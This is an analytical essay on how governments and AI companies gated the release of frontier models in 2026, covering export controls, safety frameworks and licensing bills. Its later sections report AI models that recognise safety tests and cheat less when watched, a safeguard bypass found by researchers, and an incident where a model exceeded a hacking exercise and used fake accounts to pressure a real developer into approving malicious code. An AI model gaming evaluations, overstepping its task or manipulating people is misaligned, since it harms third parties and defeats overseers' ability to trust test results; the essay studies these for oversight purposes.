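In June 2026, the US government began holding back AI models, as it already did with chip exports. Within two weeks, it intervened against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each intervention ended in less than three weeks. Chip exporters can read the rule that officials apply to them, but the government has not published the test that the AI models had to pass.

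### A threshold for review but none for release

The government's interest grew after Anthropic announced in April that an early Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409.

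The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests and a threshold that officials set through the same classified process. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, so the government may have the model for more than 30 days before the public does.

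This threshold determines which models the government examines. The order specifies what to measure in those models, but not which results would make one too dangerous to release. The threshold also considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

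Nothing in the order lets officials refuse a release. The relevant section also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence, although a White House official later described it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

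### Fable and Mythos, withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who use it to defend their own systems. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, so American officials had some chance to object.

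They changed their minds because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With particular prompts, the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

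The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit code.

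If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable was a false refusal. But this is the applicant's account, and the government has not published its own. Officials may also have worried more about the bypass itself than about those particular flaws, since someone who used it to find an easy flaw might be able to use it to find a hard one. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as well, and that the bypass reached only into this safety margin. Trying the same technique on harder and more dangerous tasks would test this claim. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong, but the public has only Anthropic's summary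 of the results. If the old safeguards were that strong, the ban is even harder to explain.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to selected American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

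At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to help with the tests, and set aside computing power for government research. None of these promises fixes the bypass Amazon found. Anthropic may have made them partly in exchange for getting Fable back, although it presents them as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. The help would let officials run tests they would otherwise lack the resources for, but it would also make the reviewer depend on the applicant for staff and computing power.

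The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the approach unprecedented. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because the government has withdrawn the controls, the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

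### GPT-5.6, held back by request

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before releasing it. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June for about 20 companies that officials had approved. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing the companies.

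OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack without help, so it fell below the most serious level of hacking risk by OpenAI's own standards. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

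It is unclear what the delay changed. OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate users, so any adjustments might have made the model stricter or more permissive. It also said on the first day of the preview that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks", so either it was very confident in its safeguards or it did not expect the government to refuse.

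The table compares the three cases.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a bypass | The same report | Officials' concerns after a private preview |
| Stage | Three days after public release | Three days after limited release | Before public release |
| Government's method | Export licence requirement | Export licence requirement | Request |
| Known evidence | Amazon's report, tests by Anthropic and CAISI | Nothing published separately from Fable | Tests by OpenAI and CAISI |
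| Known change | New classifier | Access first restored to approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies got it first |
| Time held back | 19 days | 14 days for the first approved users | 13 days |

Officials disagree about whether these reviews amounted to approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release.

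The official's statement is plainly wrong about Fable, because Anthropic could not legally have kept serving foreign users without a licence. It is formally true of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI received the government's request while its main rival's best models were still off the market, and it could easily have guessed what might happen if it refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

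### A secret framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement in detail. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that only the companies that attended would learn the details. Gao adds that some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and that no single department was in charge.

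Gao also reports that the framework applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. For now, the government would not ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, this exempts the wrong models, since Anthropic could switch Fable off but could not have recalled published weights. The exemption does little harm as long as open models remain well behind closed ones, but it would be a serious gap if a developer published the weights of a model with Mythos's abilities.

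On 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter sent by ARI (2026), an AI policy campaign group, they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also helps the large companies that have seen the rules, because developers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview. A newcomer can't prepare evidence for a test it hasn't seen. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that basic matters still had not been settled publicly, including which models the framework covers.

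There may be good reasons to keep part of the review process secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to do badly on them and avoid being covered. Details of how a model attacks a power grid could also help attackers. But these reasons for hiding the contents of the tests don't explain why the public can't know how long a review takes, who decides, or how a company can appeal.

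The government has not published a list or count of the models it has reviewed since GPT-5.6. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. Conner asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it removes an independent check on CAISI's results.

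### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

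By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It adds no approval gate, since a company that misses every deadline can still release its next model. The auditors could be its most useful part because they might see test results that the company would not otherwise show to anyone, but that depends on what they may look at and who reads their findings. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and a government reviewer who relied on the audit would again be seeing evidence that the applicant had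 selected.

### How little two decisions can show

The government has let through Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 in two decisions. Fable and Mythos count as one because they share a model and the government acted on both with one letter. Two approvals are compatible with almost any degree of strictness. A gate that permanently stopped half of the models it held back would still have released both of these one time in four, and a gate that stopped three-quarters would have done so about one time in 16.

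The speed of the releases doesn't help much either. Suppose there are only two possibilities. A strict gate releases 80% of the models it holds within a few weeks, after the developer has repaired them, and a weak gate gives in every time. If both seemed equally likely in May, two quick releases would raise the chance that the gate is weak only from 50% to 61%. (These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any strict gate that usually accepts a repair.)

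The details of the Fable case are more informative than the outcome, though they support different conclusions. The government withdrew a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, on evidence the company considered trivial, which shows that a review gate can stop a deployment. The repair also worked in a limited sense, because the technique that succeeded on 12 June almost never works now.

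But Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. If the government required safeguards that nobody could bypass, Fable still fails that standard, as every other model would. If it required only that no bypass give attackers a dangerous new ability, Fable apparently met that standard before the ban, at least on Anthropic's evidence. Under either standard, the new classifier made little difference to whether Fable should be on the market. It would have mattered under an intermediate standard, such as a requirement that developers promptly fix every known bypass. Officials may have had such a standard in mind, or they may have reacted to an alarming report and then looked for a way to back down.

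Neither case tested what the government would do with a dangerous model that was hard to fix. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build the classifier, and OpenAI lost less time than that by starting with a small group of customers. In a harder case, the developer might have to weaken the model badly or abandon it after spending billions of dollars on training, so the pressure to approve it would be much greater. Customers, investors and the company would all notice a refusal, but if a criminal later used an approved model to break into a hospital's computers, investigators might never identify the model. The earlier comparison of visible and hidden errors suggests that reviewers who fear blame will lean towards release.

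The quiet months since July are equally hard to interpret. Developers may now strengthen their safeguards before officials see a model, which would be a success for the gate. They may be agreeing to changes in private. Or officials may have become reluctant to object to anything after they were criticised for the Fable ban.

Outsiders could tell these explanations apart with fairly modest records. The government would have to publish how many models it had examined, how long each review took, how often it asked for changes and how often a developer refused. Independent experts with security clearances could compare the test results before and after the changes for a sample of cases. The surveillance court handles more sensitive material, and its annual figures still separate the applications it granted from those it modified or denied.

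### Too much power or too little

The administration's case rests on speed and flexibility. The order's preamble credits American leadership in AI to light regulation, and at the signing of the accord the vice president argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A voluntary arrangement can start within weeks, and as models improve, officials can change the tests without waiting for Congress. A staggered release also gives intelligence agencies time to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments get the model. The summer's events partly support this case. Mythos-class models arrived before any law covering them, so the government had to use its existing powers. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking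 abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

Critics answer that officials have acquired the power of a licensing agency without any of its limits. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the government could secretly let only one political party use a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. The article's concern is that outsiders could not tell if it had, and that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

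This argument is strong even if the Fable decision was right. The left-leaning think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president clear power to temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Drug companies already have a right of appeal, whereas Anthropic received a letter with no specifics at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

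Others, including Anthropic, think the review is too weak. In the statement objecting to the loss of Fable, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. According to Gao, the company also favours compulsory testing and independent evaluation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would bind its competitors equally, but the argument does not depend on that interest. A developer can decline to take part in the present arrangement, and officials cannot stop it unless they find another law to use, as they did in June. Officials also have no instruction to examine anything except hacking. Just before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. This danger is different from a criminal misusing a model, and a customer list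 approved by the government would do little to prevent it.

The two complaints are compatible, because officials have wide discretion over a company that wants to stay on good terms with them but little authority over one that doesn't care. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, described the arrangement to Yicai as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Bills now before Congress would replace some of this discretion with law.

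### Registration in China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

China has something close to an approval gate. Since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

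The company files a report assessing its own service, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. American developers have no comparable published targets. Many of the questions concern politics, since the risks companies must test for include content that undermines state power or "socialist core values". A model could therefore pass easily even if it were very good at hacking.

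The agency reported that 302 services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total has presumably grown a good deal since. The agency names the services that succeed but does not publish how many applied, and there is no public count of refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. A company whose service fails the tests can revise it and try again, and the list will eventually show one success without showing how many attempts it took or whether the standard was the same each time.

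## Release decisions inside AI companies

Developers have usually decided that they want to release a frontier model before a government examines it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make that decision under a published safety framework. These frameworks are approval gates that the applicant runs itself. The company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

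### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the company has assessed catastrophic risks adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway.

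Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds, such as a model being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. For each one, the company sets out its own plans beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which generally call for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the stricter recommendations on its own. That leaves the company to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, and it explains its judgement in a report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

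OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Before releasing a model that reaches "High" capability in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

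Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions. Google decides internally whether its precautions are good enough. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", but only to inform and guide its approach. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

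When tests are inconclusive, the companies have tended to add safeguards and release the model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold required. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT Agent. This is more cautious than treating an inconclusive test as a pass, but it depends on the safeguards being effective.

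### How Anthropic's promises changed

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The table shows the most relevant changes and the company's reasons for them.

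| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | The abilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards |
| October 2024 | The longest gap between full rounds of testing doubles to six months' worth of improvements | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
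| May 2025 | The stronger security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier through a bypass of the safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals do | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research does not count as crossed if AI speeds up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

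The timing of the May 2025 change is awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before first releasing a model under it. Its reason is only partly convincing. Anthropic was concerned about many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and an employee who stole the model and published it would create that danger.

The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to the policy, Anthropic feared a situation in which one company stops while careless rivals carry on, which had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. A less friendly reading is that Anthropic dropped the one promise that could have forced it to stop, at about the time keeping it might have become expensive.

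Later events give that reading some support. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, and titled that part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

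METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already suggested that Anthropic might be late. It reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

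Crossing this threshold now requires little. Anthropic has planned ambitious security research, fuller records of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold only in two situations. The first is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is that all competitors who have or will soon have one can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither situation applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

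Some revisions strengthened oversight. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a dated list of its changes, so outsiders can follow them, unlike changes to the US government's secret framework. The policy therefore changed openly rather than through hidden drift. Taken together, though, the revisions have greatly narrowed the circumstances in which the company must stop.

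### Measuring risk against rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering its requirements, the company would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

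*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributed the clause to growing competitive pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". That comparison exaggerates the change a little, because the old "medium" limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" and "Critical" now describe what the model can do before safeguards. Still, the old limit was a fixed ceiling. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearer but "underspecified", and not much of a commitment, because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

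OpenAI also chose to stop tracking the risk that its models could manipulate people on a large scale, and said it would handle this through its terms of use. A year later, harmful manipulation reappeared among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI apparently restored the category because of those requirements.

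A company has a reasonable argument for considering its rivals when it decides whether to release a model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model deprives honest users of its benefits and prevents little harm. This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it at once.

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Criminals will do 100 units of harm if either model is available and 105 if both are. The first release therefore adds 100 units and the second only 5, so the second company can truthfully say that its release makes hardly any difference. The first company can then say the same, because withdrawing its model would prevent only 5 units while the other remained available. A fixed limit of 20 units would have stopped both releases, but under a test of added risk each model now passes, even though withdrawing both would prevent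 all 105 units of harm.

A weak release by one company therefore changes the result of every other company's test, much as one cleared medical device can support clearance of the next. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival only partly limits this effect. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of misuse and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 60% and still keep the promise. The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

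Anthropic's version has a better check, because the board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. The company must also say so when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Neither requirement sets a level of risk at which approval must be refused.

### Mythos Preview and other delays

In the best-known case of a company holding back its own model, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it would not release the model generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

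The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had good grounds for concern, even if the publicity also made its product sound impressive.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about hacking. The company seems to have restricted Mythos at its own discretion. A revision to the policy on 2 April had made clear that Anthropic might pause a release even when none of its commitments required it to. This speaks well of the people who made the decision, but the most important restriction so far did not come from the policy's written thresholds. Different managers under more commercial pressure could have released the model without breaking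 any of them.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. The restriction had therefore delayed a conditional approval, which gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build safeguards. The US government's export controls took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release.

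Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. News reports described the delay differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. According to the most specific account, from TechCrunch and quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security.

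A pause in releases holds back a finished product, while a delay in training only postpones having a product to judge. Either way, the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and that it faces mounting criticism from people in AI safety who were once its closest allies.

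None of the three companies is publicly known to have abandoned a finished model for good because its framework forbade the release. This is weak evidence that the frameworks are lax, because a company can retrain a model until it passes or quietly drop a bad one, and outsiders would not count either as a refusal. Clinical trial records show how many drugs their developers abandon, but AI companies publish nothing comparable about their models.

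### Models that suspect a test

All these decisions rely on tests, and the newest models often suspect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model will deceive people or break rules when it has the chance.

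The 96% figure measures suspicion of being tested, not cheating. A model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes its behavior, and there is much less evidence about that.

Anthropic has examined its models' internal states for signs that awareness of being tested affects their choices. Its researchers used tools that partly read those states, and a second AI model judged whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. Some of the affected choices may have been harmless, or even more cautious than usual.

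*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which an artificial environment tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the figure to 7%, so a tester who announced the test would have seen only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating in this trap. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

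OpenAI has the same problem. It says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

### When the model is wrong about the test

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did then, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5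 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real looks at least partly like an excuse. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

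Newer models behaved better in this exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at noticing tests. A company deciding on a release needs to know which explanation is right, and it can't determine that from good test results alone.

### What a pass proves

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test caught 40 of the 50 unsafe ones, so a model that passed had only a 1.16% chance of being unsafe. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 20 of the 50, and 30 unsafe models pass along with 855 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is then 3.4%, well above the 1.96% limit that applied when the possible loss was 50 times the benefit. A reviewer who didn't know this would still estimate the chance at 1.16% and approve the model.

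Adding more tests of the same kind helps little, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others. A pass still shows that the model behaves well in the situations tested, at least when it may be under observation. A failure is more informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects it is being tested may well misbehave when unobserved.

Companies do use other evidence. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers monitoring of internal use, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It argues, among other things, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This argument is reasonable but limited, because NASA also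 took comfort from earlier flights, and it is weaker if the new models are better at hiding their faults.

Testers also often have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. A short test can easily miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations, or a bypass that takes an attacker three weeks to find. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, but it can release a model without waiting for their comments.

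METR has had more access than most outsiders, including to extensive private data. But the published version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check how it reached them. Its review of the models of 15 July appeared almost four months later, on 5 November, and Anthropic released the next generation four days after that.

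## Licensing proposals and the design of a deployment gate

AI companies can, under their own frameworks, release a new model before outsiders have finished reviewing the previous one. Several American proposals would give the government a say in release decisions, but only one of the four compared here would require a developer to wait for a regulator's approval.

### Four proposals

The main bill in Congress is the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It leaves developers free to release models but lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in government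 tests. The strictest proposal, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), comes from outside Congress and adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new aircraft designs.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Secretary suspects an emergency | The Commerce Department petitions a court | Training above a set amount of computing | Plans to train with more than 10^26 operations |
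| Default before a decision | Release allowed | Release allowed | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | No training or release |
| Burden of proof | Government | Government | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | Developer |
| Threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar harm | Taking part, with no pass mark | Every item on an agreed list of requirements |
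| Effect of silence | Model stays available | Model stays available | No verdict to wait for | Developer waits |
| Time limit | Orders last 45 days, then 90, renewable | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Testing programme starts within 90 days of enactment | A schedule agreed for each project |
| Appeal | Hearing, then a court that defers to the Secretary | A court decides from the start | No refusal to appeal | None in the scheme |

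The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a developer release a model that did badly in the Energy Department's evaluation programme, because the department would have no power to refuse a release. Developers would still have to hand over materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Those that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports. The department would only send Congress a yearly recommendation on how to oversee such systems, although Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that the programme would certainly grow into active regulation.

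Salvador would put a gate at each stage of a model's development. To get permission to train, a developer predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. If the model turns out far more capable than predicted, a board of officials and outside experts can stop the run. While training continues, the regulator and the developer draw up the requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one. In aviation, such requirements are very specific. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions of its own. The regulator then repeats a sample of the experiments. Its final approval lists the permitted ways to deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal.

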